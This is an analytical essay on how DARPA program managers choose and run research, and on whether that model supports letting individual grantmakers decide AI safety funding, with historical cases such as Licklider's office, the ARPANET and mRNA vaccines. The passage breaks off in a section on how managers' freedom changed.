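# The DARPA program manager model as a precedent for trusting individual funders in AI safety

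## How DARPA's program managers choose and run research

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US defense department agency that funds research on military technologies too uncertain for the armed services to fund themselves. It runs no laboratories. It hires technical experts for a few years each as program managers, who each design a research program, choose outside teams to fund, and move money around depending on how the work goes. Some people who want foundations to fund AI safety (research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm) more boldly cite this arrangement as a precedent for trusting the judgment of individual grantmakers. How good a precedent it is depends on what DARPA managers can decide, which is mostly determined by the agency's procedures.

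President Eisenhower founded the agency as ARPA in early 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1. Its mission has since been to prevent technological surprise and to create it. DARPA gives its enacted budget for fiscal year 2026 as $4.322 billion, and the president has asked Congress for $5.039 billion for 2027. The agency is usually said to have roughly 100 program managers. That count comes from *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), when the managers oversaw about $3 billion a year, or about $30 million each. Program managers report to the directors of six technical offices, who report to the agency's director.

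Azoulay and colleagues compared DARPA with ARPA-E, the energy department's copy of it, and named four elements that make up what they call the ARPA model:

- **Organizational flexibility:** few layers of management, independence from the rest of the department, fixed terms, and freedom from the usual civil service hiring rules and standard contracts.
- **Bottom-up program design:** the managers, not the leadership, come up with the programs.
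- **Discretion in project selection:** managers pick projects on their own expert judgment.
- **Active project management:** managers change a project's goals, budget or length while it runs, or end it.

They suspect that the four elements only work well together, so a funder who gave individuals discretion over selection but took no part in projects afterwards might do worse than DARPA. As of 2018, nobody had tested this. The independence in the first element has also become less certain. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael told senators that the department had consolidated DARPA and five other offices under his leadership. He presented this as a way to reduce duplication and did not discuss how managers choose research.

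### Hiring and the fixed term

DARPA recruits program managers largely through informal channels. Departing managers suggest successors, and office directors ask researchers they know for names, according to *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* (Windham, 2019). DARPA also takes applications from US citizens, who describe the program they would like to run. Professors can usually take leave from their universities, but people from companies generally have to resign and accept lower pay. Hiring can be quick. Jinendra Ranka, a laboratory scientist with hardly any management experience, started work three weeks after his interview with the agency's director, as he recalls in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* (Ranka, 2019).

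DARPA currently offers program managers a two-year appointment with a possible extension to four, according to its *What is a Program Manager?* Ranka puts the typical stay at three to five years, and *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a former manager's account for the Computing Research Association (CRA), gives a maximum of six. Managers' badges show the date their appointments expire.

The agency treats this turnover as a strength. In DARPA (2016), the agency's admiring account of itself, titled *Innovation at DARPA*, office directors argue that a short term creates urgency, brings in new ideas and keeps people from growing cautious. One of them, Stefanie Tompkins, also estimated that 30 percent of new hires turn out to be "amazing", and said nobody can know beforehand which ones. This is a weakness in a system that depends on picking the right people, and short contracts partly address it.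 Ranka explains that the agency does not renew a manager's contract if it thinks they are doing a poor job.

### From an idea to an approved program

New program managers at DARPA start without an approved program of their own. Larry Jackel, a physicist who knew machine learning but had never worked on robots, describes the usual start in Jackel (2019), *Program Management at DARPA*. The agency first gave him two robotics programs that were nearing their end. He spent six months watching field tests and asking questions, worked out what was holding the robots back, and then proposed three programs of his own.

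Managers gather ideas mainly by talking to people. They visit university scientists, company researchers and government laboratories to learn what is becoming possible, and they ask military officers what the services will need in the long term. Ranka estimates that a manager can spend up to a quarter of their time traveling. Managers also hold workshops, and they often pay for "seedlings", quick studies that gather enough evidence to turn disbelief in an idea into mere doubt. At ARPA-E, where the title is program director, this stage can take 18 months of a three-year term.

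Every proposed program then has to answer a list of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has eight of them, which in substance run:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new about your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who cares, and what would change if it worked?
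5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which "exams", midway and at the end, will show whether it has succeeded?

Ranka thinks the questions can expose a program that nobody has thought through, but that good answers do not make success likely. He knows of no way to predict whether a program will succeed.

The manager takes the answers first to the director of a technical office and then to an agency-wide panel, the Tech Council. The agency's director and deputy director make the final decision. DARPA describes this as a way to avoid the bland choices that committees tend to vote for. Jackel's three programs went through two offices, whose directors helped him prepare his case. Tony Tether, then the agency's director, made the decision. Jackel calls this process fairly typical.

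So no manager can start a program alone, and the leadership can't easily start one without a manager. Office directors sometimes hire with a research area in mind, but in DARPA's account no program starts until a capable manager wants to run it. The defense analyst Richard Van Atta similarly told Congress, in testimony that Azoulay and colleagues quote, that nobody tells the manager what to do, though the manager needs the approval of both directors. Two layers of approval is very few for a government agency, and the sums can be large. Gill Pratt, who ran DARPA's robotics work after Jackel, had about $50 million a year for six years.

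### The call for proposals and the choice of teams

After getting approval, the manager writes a public call for proposals, which DARPA calls a broad agency announcement. It sets out the goals and the measures of success but leaves the technical approach to the bidders. Lawyers, contracting officers and others must clear the text. The call's criteria for judging proposals must include scientific and technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, and realistic costs, and the manager may add others.

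Jackel had perhaps a hundred proposals to read, and his calls drew five to ten times as many as he could fund. Since a good proposal takes several people about a month to write, this wasted a great deal of researchers' time. Managers now often ask for a short abstract first. They can consult others about it, but they decide whether to encourage or discourage a full proposal. A discouraged team can normally still apply. DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), a call open until August 2027, accepts both executive summaries and abstracts.

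Most public funders of science choose proposals by peer review. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the main US funders of university research, send proposals to outside experts, mostly other researchers. In the simplest version, each expert gives a score, and the funder averages the scores and funds the highest-scoring proposals until the money runs out. The reasoning is that nobody can foresee the result of research, so funders should pool the opinions of those who know most about the subject. Azoulay and colleagues argue that pooling opinions favors proposals that nobody much objects to, and they cite evidence that reviewers are biased against novelty. If they are right, peer review would lead an agency looking for breakthroughs to reject the kind of proposals it was set up to find.

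DARPA reviews proposals, though not through peer review in that sense. Federal procurement rules require a "peer or scientific review process", and DARPA has built its own. According to the agency's staff guide (DARPA, 2023), the manager chooses the reviewers, who must be government employees, and reads every proposal as one of them. Each proposal needs at least three reviewers if the agency expects any award above $2 million. Otherwise, the manager may be the only reviewer if the office director agrees. Outside specialists can comment on the parts they know about. The reviewers write down each proposal's strengths and weaknesses and mark it "selectable" or "not selectable", without adding up points.

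The reviews do not bind the manager, who can argue with a reviewer and, if the reviewer still disagrees, overrule the verdict by explaining why in writing. DARPA's *Soliciting, Evaluating, and Selecting Proposals Under Broad Agency Announcements and Research Announcements* (2024) requires the manager's recommendation to represent their "independent judgment". The manager weighs the reviews along with the available money and the balance of the whole program, which may mean funding rival approaches to the same problem.

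The program manager recommends which proposals to fund, but the office director makes the final decision. The director may approve the manager's list, demand a new evaluation, substitute other proposals or withdraw funding from the whole program. The manager does not have to change the recommendation if they disagree with the director, who must explain in writing any decision that departs from it.

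Jackel remembers a looser arrangement. His team of government reviewers ranked the proposals and took the list to Tether, the director, who told them how many the budget would cover. Neither Jackel nor Ranka mentions a superior removing a proposing team from a list. This is weak evidence that it seldom happens, but they are only two former managers, and Ranka warns that every manager will describe a different DARPA.

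Other limits address conflicts of interest. A manager on loan from Stanford, for example, may not review Stanford's proposals or later supervise its work. A manager who helped select a contractor for an award above $10 million may not take pay from that contractor for a year. Once proposals have arrived, all contact with the bidders must go through a contracting officer.

The process is fast for a government agency. DARPA's sample schedule allows 28 days from the arrival of proposals to the office director's decision. Ranka says it takes about six months to get from program approval to the start of technical work, although the stages he lists (a month for the call, 45 to 60 days for bidding, two months for evaluation and three for contracting) add up to nearly eight.

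### Running the program

Managers have the most freedom once the work has begun. Jackel reported to his superiors on each program about once a year and said he "largely" had full autonomy in between. He used it to suggest machine learning methods to the robotics teams and to help plan the field tests. The companies, universities and laboratories that DARPA pays, which it calls performers, report every quarter and have to reach milestones the manager set at the start. Most public funders let researchers direct their own work after awarding a grant, but DARPA gives much of that control to the manager.

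Ranka expects a program's milestones to change as it uncovers unforeseen problems. Some DARPA directors have let program managers adjust milestones freely, while others have insisted on formal approval. Managers' freedom has varied in other ways too over the decades. When a project fails to produce results, DARPA stops it and moves the money to something more promising. Ranka compares the agency's director and the office director to a company's board, and the program manager to its chief executive. The two directors can add money, order a change of course or close the program down.

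At the end of 2015, DARPA stopped developing the launch vehicle for ALASA, a program to launch small satellites cheaply from an aircraft in flight. The design depended on a propellant that combined fuel and oxidizer in one liquid, and tests showed that the mixture was dangerously volatile. Private companies were also cutting the cost of reaching orbit by other means. Turnover among program managers makes such decisions easier, because a new manager inherits programs that were somebody else's idea and feels free to cut them.

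The last stage is transition, the handover of a result to a military service or company that will develop and use it. Managers are mainly responsible for this too, with help from a support office that knows the services. Jeff Rogers, a manager who wanted soldiers to wear a sensor for the pressure waves that cause brain injuries, took his design to special forces troops at Fort Bragg. They told him they would never wear it. He found out what they would wear, and troops in the field were soon using 10,000 smaller sensors.

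Ranka estimates that only 5 to 10 percent of programs meet their goals and pass to users, and says that DARPA doesn't count the rest as failures if the manager properly understood the problem and the risks. That handover can also take five or ten years, longer than most managers stay, so the manager who backed a program has often left before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Azoulay and colleagues point out that the result need not affect that manager's next job.

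## The argument from DARPA to trusting individual grantmakers

On June 13, 2013, Allan Steinhardt, a former DARPA program manager and chief scientist, explained the agency to Holden Karnofsky, Cari Tuna and Dario Amodei, who were interested in funding research. Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Tuna had co-founded Good Ventures, the foundation through which she and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, give away most of their fortune. Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford's medical school. GiveWell and Good Ventures were then building the joint project that became Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving and is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety.

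In GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Allan Steinhardt on June 13, 2013* (2013), Steinhardt said that DARPA does not use peer review. He said that at a typical funder, an administrator asks an applicant's competitors to judge the proposal, while DARPA leaves the decision to managers who have done similar research. He also said there was a lot of evidence that peer review harms innovation because researchers take turns judging one another, but the notes include none of it.

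He thought the absence of tenure also helped, because people with limited time drop work that isn't making progress. He described a hierarchy in which people have more autonomy toward the bottom. Congress sets the budget and has the final say over broad goals, but the goals don't prescribe a method. He thought the pitch for a new program allowed a debate that peer review doesn't. Once the directors approve a program, the manager decides how to spend the money, including whether to offer a prize or award grants.

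Steinhardt overstated the point about peer review, at least as a description of DARPA's current rules, which require government employees to review proposals. But he was right that an applicant's competitors don't decide whether it gets funded.

He also didn't advise his listeners to copy the program manager. He suggested that philanthropists fund work that is politically awkward for a government, such as studying people's travel patterns to prepare for a pandemic. AI does not come up in the notes. Karnofsky and Tuna had therefore heard how DARPA works years before Karnofsky published his views on delegating grant decisions. He didn't mention DARPA when he published those views, so it is harder to say whether he and Tuna took anything from what they heard.

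### Karnofsky's case for trusting people

In 2016 Karnofsky set out an approach he called hits-based giving, which means accepting many failed grants in the hope that a few very large successes outweigh them. He started from expected value, which multiplies the size of each possible result by its probability. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths has the same expected value as one with a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000.

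That sum doesn't favor long shots by itself. Karnofsky favored them because foundations are unusually free to take them, since they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public. He also pointed to a few philanthropic gambles that paid off enormously, including the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He compared the approach to venture capital. His examples don't include DARPA, though it would have suited the argument too.

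Karnofsky argued that if many people with different views have to compromise on a grant, the result will probably be defensible but is unlikely to be extraordinary. He therefore wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, and hoped that the staff member who knew the most about a cause would eventually determine most of its grants. He accepted that this had drawbacks, since specialists tend to be friends with the people they might fund. He would not exclude friends from giving advice or seeking money, but he wanted staff to disclose such ties and look for opposing views.

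Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, developed this into a comparison of three ways for a donor to delegate, using the example of a malaria research grant. Under a project-based approach, a program officer (the foundation employee who finds and recommends grants) presents the research plan to the donor, who judges it. Under a people-based approach, the donor trusts the officer and approves the grant without knowing the details. Under a process-based approach, the donor asks several reviewers to rate each proposal against fixed criteria and combines the ratings with a formula. Karnofsky cites the National Institutes of Health as a funder that often works this way.

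Karnofsky thought the people-based approach would give the best results when done well. He objected to judging projects because the donor usually knows much less than the officer. Officers then tend to recommend grants that are easy to justify over the ones they think are best, which wastes the expertise the donor hired them for. With fixed processes, applicants learn to write for the criteria, decisions are slow, and the rules can't accommodate a good idea that their designers did not foresee. Combining many opinions also removes the unusual judgments that hits-based giving depends on. He considered processes a good choice for funders who mainly want to avoid looking unfair or backing poor work, and said government funders often fit that description. The essay never mentions DARPA, a government funder that mostly doesn't fit it, though this was the natural place to do so.

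He was frank about what could go wrong with trusting people:

- Everything depends on choosing the right people, and he knew of no quick and reliable way to do that. The only good test he had found was to work with someone for a long time.
- The more a donor defers, the more room there is for arbitrary decisions, such as grants based on relationships instead of merit.
- A donor who simply looks for impressive people will tend to find those who are already successful, in fields that are already popular. That is a problem for a funder looking for neglected causes.

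DARPA has the hiring problem too, and partly addresses it with short contracts. Open Philanthropy addressed it with a rule that Karnofsky described as an experiment. He and Tuna, who then signed off on all grants, wanted to understand at least 50 percent of an officer's portfolio fairly well and be highly excited about it. For another 40 percent, they only needed to see how the grants might look very exciting to someone who knew more. On the last 10 percent, they were willing to defer completely, even if they could see no case for a grant, as long as the grant could not do too much harm. The part they understood let them keep checking whether to trust the officer on the rest.

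The 50/40/10 rule is much more cautious than the argument before it. Officers had to write up the case for every grant and answer questions about it, and Karnofsky acknowledged that the work looked very project-based as a result. He aimed to defer more to each officer as the two came to understand each other.

DARPA doesn't fit neatly into his people-based category either. A manager who pitches a program to the agency's director is doing almost exactly what the officer does in Karnofsky's illustration of the project-based approach, trying to convince a donor or a board that a plan will work. DARPA's leaders give the manager most of their trust later, in running a program they have already approved. But under Karnofsky's 10 percent, the donor defers on whether to fund something at all. DARPA is a poor precedent for that, since no program there goes ahead unless the director is persuaded.

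### Reinhardt's explanation of DARPA's success

The engineer Benjamin Reinhardt made the case for DARPA's program managers much more directly. In *Why Does Darpa Work?* (2020), he credits the agency with driving the creation of GPS, personal computers and the Internet, among other things, and asks which of its features others could copy outside defense. *Why and how does DARPA work?*, a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces his central claim that the model depends on exceptional program managers.

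In Reinhardt's account, program managers take control from their directors, because a program has to pass only one official checkpoint before it starts, and from researchers, because managers can move money quickly between teams. Managers also take on risk by building a high-risk program out of projects that are each less risky. A team can do its own part well even if the whole program fails, and the manager is responsible for whether the projects work together. Reinhardt thinks this lets DARPA take on problems that other kinds of funder can't.

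That single checkpoint includes a technical examination by the Tech Council. The economist Arnold Kling quotes Reinhardt's description of the arrangement and likens it to an external audit. Council members can ask deep technical questions about any part of a program, but they can only advise the director, so the director and the manager remain fully responsible. A foundation could copy this fairly cheaply by having experts question a grantmaker without giving them a vote.

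Reinhardt estimates that only 5 to 10 of every 100 DARPA programs produce transformative research, and that DARPA ends only 10 percent of projects early. The first number matches Ranka's estimate for programs that meet their goals and pass to users, but a program can do that without transforming anything, so the two estimates do not confirm each other. A low success rate is also weak evidence about whether program managers choose well, because a good hits-based funder would expect one and a bad funder might have the same record. To tell them apart, one would need to know how often committees produce transformative research with similar funding, and how large the successes were. The figure for early endings is surprising because DARPA has a reputation for cutting disappointing projects. If it is right, managers must do most of their steering in ways other than ending projects.

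When an employer says a job needs talent but can't say what training it needs, Reinhardt takes that as a sign that nobody has worked out how to do the job systematically. People who cite him for "the ARPA model" may therefore be crediting DARPA with more structure than it has. He also expects people who would make good program managers to do well at hedge funds and young startups, so a foundation that wants them has to compete with both.

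*Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argues more generally that privately managed research is often more efficient because whoever designs the research also controls the money. It cites Arati Prabhakar, a former DARPA director, who considers this a big part of why empowered program managers succeed. But IFP uses the principle to argue for funding independent research organizations, and it is not obvious that it supports trusting individual grantmakers at all. A DARPA manager designs the program, whereas at a foundation the applicants usually design the work, so applying the principle there could mean giving them more freedom and the program officer less.

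### Who applies the model to AI safety

Few people in AI safety make the argument from DARPA outright, and the clearest example concerns a government agency. In July 2020, when the UK was planning its own version of ARPA, Bostrom, Belfield and Hilton, researchers at Oxford and Cambridge centers that studied catastrophic risks, sent recommendations to a parliamentary committee. They wanted the agency to make risks from AI one of its focus areas. They suggested topics such as defenses against inputs designed to fool AI systems, ways to test systems before anyone uses them in settings where mistakes could kill, and mathematical proofs that a system will behave as intended.

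They also wanted the agency to follow DARPA in making managers "singularly responsible for funding decisions", giving them authority to start programs quickly, and replacing them after three to five years. Sole responsibility for funding goes further than DARPA's own rules, which give an office director the final say.

Bostrom and his co-authors did not want managers to act without checks, though. They warned about the early ARPA, where in their telling program officers acting alone did serious harm, such as creating the defoliants used in Vietnam, Agent Orange among them. They considered this danger highly serious in AI safety and biosecurity, where one person's mistake could hurt a great many others. So they proposed that:

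- the agency screen every program proposal for ethical and social problems before it starts, and keep watching the research as it proceeds;
- managers ask beforehand whether they might regret developing a technology, for instance because someone could misuse it;
- colleagues attack a proposal's weak points before the manager pitches it;
- the agency review each program every six months, and the director be able to end it quickly.

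They took several of their ideas from IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. IARPA aims for about half its programs to fail technically. This version of the model is demanding, and a funder that let individuals decide freely but left out the reviews could not claim these authors' support.

The UK agency now exists as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2026) says its fixed terms draw on the ARPA model. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a forum post, reports that one of ARIA's Programme Directors would grant £10 million to £50 million for AI safety over three years.

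Philanthropists in other areas of science cite DARPA much more freely. Regina Dugan and Kaigham Gabriel, two former leaders of the agency, run Wellcome Leap, a DARPA-like funder of health research supported by the Wellcome Trust. They have proposed that philanthropy fund more organizations like it. An MIT lecturer who has written on the DARPA model welcomes the idea in *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, a 2022 set of replies to them in Issues in Science and Technology. Governments find it hard to admit that they spent public money on something that failed, and philanthropy may be less constrained in this way. The lecturer also responds to the worry that foundations are too small by noting that ARPA-E has made important progress with a tenth of DARPA's budget.

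A former Google executive supports the model in the same forum but asks what will replace the defense department as a customer. The military often buys what DARPA's research makes possible, whereas the results of research funded by a charity may never reach the market. Renaissance Philanthropy, another science funder, advertises that one of its staff created and ran nine programs at DARPA. That record is a reason to trust this person, but only indirectly a reason to trust program managers in general.

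AI safety funders have adopted practices that resemble DARPA's without citing DARPA as the reason. The closest match is at Coefficient Giving, whose May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes grantmakers who identify a gap in the field, recruit someone to found a project that fills it, and help the project start quickly. A new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, about what the average DARPA manager oversaw annually in 2018. But the post argues from the shortage of grantmakers and the urgency of the problem, and does not mention DARPA.

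Regranting, in which a funder gives selected individuals a budget to grant onward on their own judgment, has different origins from the DARPA model. Manifund, which runs a regranting program for AI safety, says the program takes its inspiration from the Future Fund's regrants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants, and Fast Grants. *Manifund 2025 Regrants* argues that regranting encourages speculative grants and avoids the problems of committee review, and it compares regrantors to private investors who write small early checks for startups. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) calls them "part-time program officers" and says they supply good taste and leads on people worth funding. A DARPA manager, by comparison, works full time and writes the goals that every team has to meet.

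One Open Philanthropy grant, to the policy research institute RAND Corporation, has a closer link to DARPA. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* (2024) explains that it gave $2.5 million for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The stated reasons include his earlier work at IARPA, an agency modeled on DARPA that he once directed, and his time at a think tank and in the White House. Open Philanthropy did trust one person's judgment here, but its decision was about Matheny and did not include a claim that foundations should adopt IARPA's methods.

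DARPA also comes up on AI safety forums because it funds AI research. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* and *AICRAFT* both concern DARPA funding for such research, and neither presents the agency as a model for grantmakers.

### The argument as premises

Since hardly anyone has written the argument out for AI safety philanthropy, it has to be put together from Karnofsky's reasons for trusting people, Reinhardt's explanation of DARPA and the recommendations of Bostrom and his co-authors. It comes in two strengths. The strong version holds that AI safety funders should copy the DARPA model:

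1. DARPA has produced more important technology than other ways of funding research would have produced with the same money.
2. The main reason is the freedom its program managers have to design programs, choose teams and redirect money. Its large budget, its military customers and luck matter less.
3. That freedom would work about as well in AI safety as in the fields where DARPA has succeeded.
4. AI safety funders can find people as capable as DARPA's managers, and can tell soon enough which of them to keep.
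5. Those funders can also reproduce the rest of the model, including fixed terms, approval of each program by the leadership, and active project management.

The argument's conclusion is that AI safety funders should hire experts for fixed terms and let each of them design a program, choose whom to fund and redirect the money.

Premise 5 is included because Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the elements of the model work well only in combination. Their view of where the model applies bears on premise 3. They think it suits research with a definite mission, on technologies still in the slow early stage before rapid improvement, in fields where the existing system for turning ideas into useful technology works badly. AI safety research has a mission, and much of it is at an early stage, but it is less clear that a manager could write the kind of midterm "exam" for it that Heilmeier asked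 for.

The weak version holds only that an individual's judgment can beat a committee's:

6. A small share of grants will do most of the good that AI safety funding does, and nobody can reliably identify them beforehand.
7. Committees that combine many opinions tend to reject grants of this kind.
8. A well-chosen expert, deciding alone, will fund more of them than a committee would.
9. With reasonable checks, the extra successes are worth more than the added cost of favoritism, mistakes and harmful projects that a committee would have stopped.

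**Conclusion:** AI safety funders should let individual grantmakers make at least some grants that a committee would turn down.

DARPA's record is one possible piece of evidence for the weak version, mostly for premise 8, and a good comparison of individuals and committees at any other funder could replace it. The weak version also requires far less. A foundation could satisfy it by letting each officer decide how to spend 10 percent of their portfolio, which Karnofsky and Tuna were already trying in 2017.

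## Histories of DARPA's successes

People who credit DARPA's record to the freedom of its managers usually tell stories about a few of them. Three of the best known are about J.C.R. Licklider's computing office in the 1960s, the ARPANET (which grew into the Internet), and Dan Wattendorf's work on mRNA vaccines. How well each story supports the argument depends on what the manager decided, what other people contributed, and what would probably have happened anyway.

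### Licklider's computing office

Jack Ruina, who became ARPA's director in 1961, was the first scientist in the job. He left most research decisions to his office directors and program managers. In 1962 he set up the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) and hired Licklider, a psychologist, to run it. The office was supposed to eventually help improve command and control of military forces, which President Kennedy wanted. Licklider had the broader aim of letting people work with a computer directly, as an aid to thinking, when most computer makers were building machines that processed batches of punched cards.

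The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), which draws on Arthur Norberg and Judy O'Neill's history of the office, reports that Licklider worked largely without direction from Ruina, who was busy with missile defense. IPTO's staff judged proposals themselves, without peer review, and made large, multiyear awards. Licklider looked for the few researchers who shared his view of computing. Waldrop's *DARPA and the Internet Revolution*, an essay for the agency's fiftieth anniversary, says the researchers Licklider funded included Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at Carnegie Tech, John McCarthy at Stanford, and Douglas Engelbart, whose group built the first system to use a mouse.

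His largest project was Project MAC at MIT, where he had been a professor until 1957. It began in 1963 and had received $25 million by 1970. It centered on time-sharing, in which one expensive computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves. The agency justified the project to the military as research on command and control.

Work on time-sharing began before Licklider funded it. MIT's Computation Center had a working system in 1961, designed under a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which used peer review. Project MAC began by using that system. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) also often gave researchers small contracts, and ARPA then funded the promising ones on a larger scale.

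ONR also let its program managers choose projects at their own discretion, so discretion alone can't explain why IPTO had more influence. IPTO had far more money, with $15 million in 1965. Larry Roberts, who later ran IPTO, thought the size of each manager's budget mattered a great deal. He said in *An Interview with Lawrence G. Roberts* (Norberg, 1989) that a military research officer with $200,000 to hand out in pieces of $10,000 was in effect managing three people, and that nobody capable of more would take the job. Roberts kept his own staff to two or three people and gave each of them about $10 million to manage.

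Time-sharing would probably have spread without Licklider, but more slowly. Waldrop writes that mainstream engineers thought it absurd to use precious computer time to help people think. IBM and other manufacturers decided they had to pursue time-sharing after they saw Project MAC's early results, and by 1967 about 20 firms were competing to sell it as a service. This is fairly good evidence that Licklider's choices influenced the industry. It is less clear whether ARPA's way of managing research deserves the credit. The National Research Council warns against treating management as the key to the agency's successes in computing, and says the management stood out for being so light.

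Licklider was also an office director. Gilliam (2025) points out in *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* that in IPTO's early decades the directors often supplied the vision, while many program managers carried out someone else's idea with a lot of freedom in how they did it. At today's DARPA, Licklider would approve the managers' choices. His record is a reason to trust a well-chosen individual with a large budget, but it provides little evidence about the modern program manager's job.

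### The ARPANET

Robert Taylor, who took over IPTO in 1966, had three terminals in his Pentagon office, each connected to a different time-sharing computer. He wondered why he could not reach all three from one terminal. He also worried that ARPA was buying the same expensive equipment for one site after another. According to Waldrop, ARPA's director, Charles Herzfeld, listened to Taylor's pitch for a network for about 20 minutes and approved $1 million on the spot. Herzfeld already knew the idea from his good friend Licklider, who had been promoting it since 1963.

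Taylor was a psychologist and wanted an engineer to run the project. He chose Roberts, then at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, who turned him down several times. Roberts gave in after Herzfeld called the head of the laboratory, which got about 51 percent of its funding from ARPA. Licklider had often paid for projects years ahead, so Roberts found that he could skip a year's payments to existing projects without harming them and spend the money on new ones.

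Roberts settled the main features of the design. The network would break each message into packets, small blocks that each carry an address and travel separately. It would run over leased telephone lines and have no central computer. Much of this came from other people:

- Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation had already proposed a network without central control that could survive a nuclear attack.
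- Donald Davies's group at Britain's National Physical Laboratory had worked out a very similar scheme, and persuaded Roberts to consider much faster lines.
- Wesley Clark, a computer designer, suggested during a cab ride that a small separate computer at each site should handle the traffic.

Making researchers join the ARPANET was the decision that most needed a manager's power. ARPA's grantees wanted their own computers and did not want to share them. Roberts told Norberg that if he had put the network to a vote, the grantees would have called it a good idea for later and turned it down. Instead, he told them that ARPA would not buy them new computers until they had used up the network's spare capacity. He said that a couple of years after joining, they were raving about it.

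This episode is the strongest evidence in these histories against committees. But Roberts was describing his own success two decades later, and the researchers who voted expected to lose computer time, a stake that an outside panel would not have had. He also thought the same researchers would probably have liked to end the ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer project that ran late and on which he admitted making mistakes. A manager's freedom to overrule researchers can therefore protect a troubled project as well as a good one. Roberts did routinely ask his grantees about new proposals, and he found their opinions valuable.

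In July 1968 Roberts invited companies to bid on building the small computers and making the network run. Walden (2018), an engineer on the winning team, remembers about a dozen bidders. The National Research Council reports more than 100 respondents, which may include companies that replied without bidding. IBM and AT&T did not bid. The finalists were Raytheon, a large defense contractor, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, founded by two MIT acoustics professors.

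Roberts thought the two proposals were equally good. He explains in History of Computer Communications' *Bolt Beranek and Newman* that he chose BBN because it had a tight team, while Raytheon had many layers of managers and seemed less likely to keep to the schedule. He also knew the BBN people well. Frank Heart, who led the bid, and the core of his team had worked at Lincoln Laboratory, and Clark had recommended Heart to Taylor the year before. Licklider had worked at BBN before he joined ARPA. Roberts may have learned from these connections who could deliver, or they may just have made him more comfortable with BBN, and he would probably have found it hard to tell which.

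BBN delivered the first machine in nine months, and it was at the first site, the University of California, Los Angeles, by September 1969. Heart told History of Computer Communications that almost nobody was looking over Roberts's shoulder, and nobody over Heart's own. The Good Science Project's *The Third University of Cambridge* (2024) gives much of the credit to BBN, which was run partly like a university laboratory but could carry out long engineering projects. This fits the view that Roberts chose well, but nobody knows how Raytheon would have done. If the proposals were as close as Roberts remembered, a review panel might well have picked BBN too.

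Some kind of computer network would almost certainly have appeared without ARPA. Walden lists a packet-switching prototype at Davies's laboratory in the later 1960s, though Waldrop says Davies's group never got the money to carry out its scheme. Companies also built their own networks. By the late 1980s, IBM had annual revenue of several billion dollars from a networking system that owed little to academic research. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* acknowledges that even the Internet might have come without ARPA's money.

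ARPA's most distinctive contribution may have been making the network open to everyone, which the National Research Council considers central to its success over the companies' systems. That openness owed a lot to later decisions by other people. From 1973, Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf designed TCP/IP, the rules that let different networks exchange data. In 1986, NSF launched a network for universities that became the backbone of the Internet in the United States. Taylor also had not planned for the ARPANET's most popular use, e-mail, which a BBN engineer adapted for the network in the early 1970s. He had wanted researchers to share computers, but they ran only a few experiments of that kind.

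### mRNA vaccines

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of a virus, so that the immune system learns to recognize it. Dugan and Gabriel of Wellcome Leap credit program manager Dan Wattendorf with the vision behind DARPA's effort around 2012 to develop this technology. In 2013 Moderna announced a DARPA award of up to $25 million for work on mRNA.

Wattendorf is the only one of these figures who worked as a program manager under rules much like today's, so his case is the most relevant to a funder who wants to copy DARPA now. But the public evidence for his personal role is the thinnest. Dugan and Gabriel, as former leaders of DARPA, are well placed to know what he did, but their organization, Wellcome Leap, benefits from DARPA's reputation.

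Other people's contributions are easier to establish. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the chemical change that keeps synthetic mRNA from setting off a harmful immune reaction, work that later won them a Nobel Prize. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses from Pfizer and Moderna. The Issues in Science and Technology article by a former Google executive treats that promise as a necessary kind of complement to DARPA's research money, because it created a market. Pfizer developed its vaccine with the German company BioNTech, so Moderna was not the only route to an mRNA vaccine. One would probably have arrived without Wattendorf's program, though perhaps later, and even a few months' delay would have mattered a great deal in 2020.

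### How managers' freedom changed

In the 1960s, an ARPA office director or program manager who wanted research done could telephone a researcher. If the two agreed, the researcher sent in a proposal that ARPA had in effect already approved, according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Gilliam quotes at length. The office also accepted unsolicited proposals it liked, and held competitions for some contracts, as it did for the ARPANET. Researchers at universities outside this circle complained that ARPA overlooked them.

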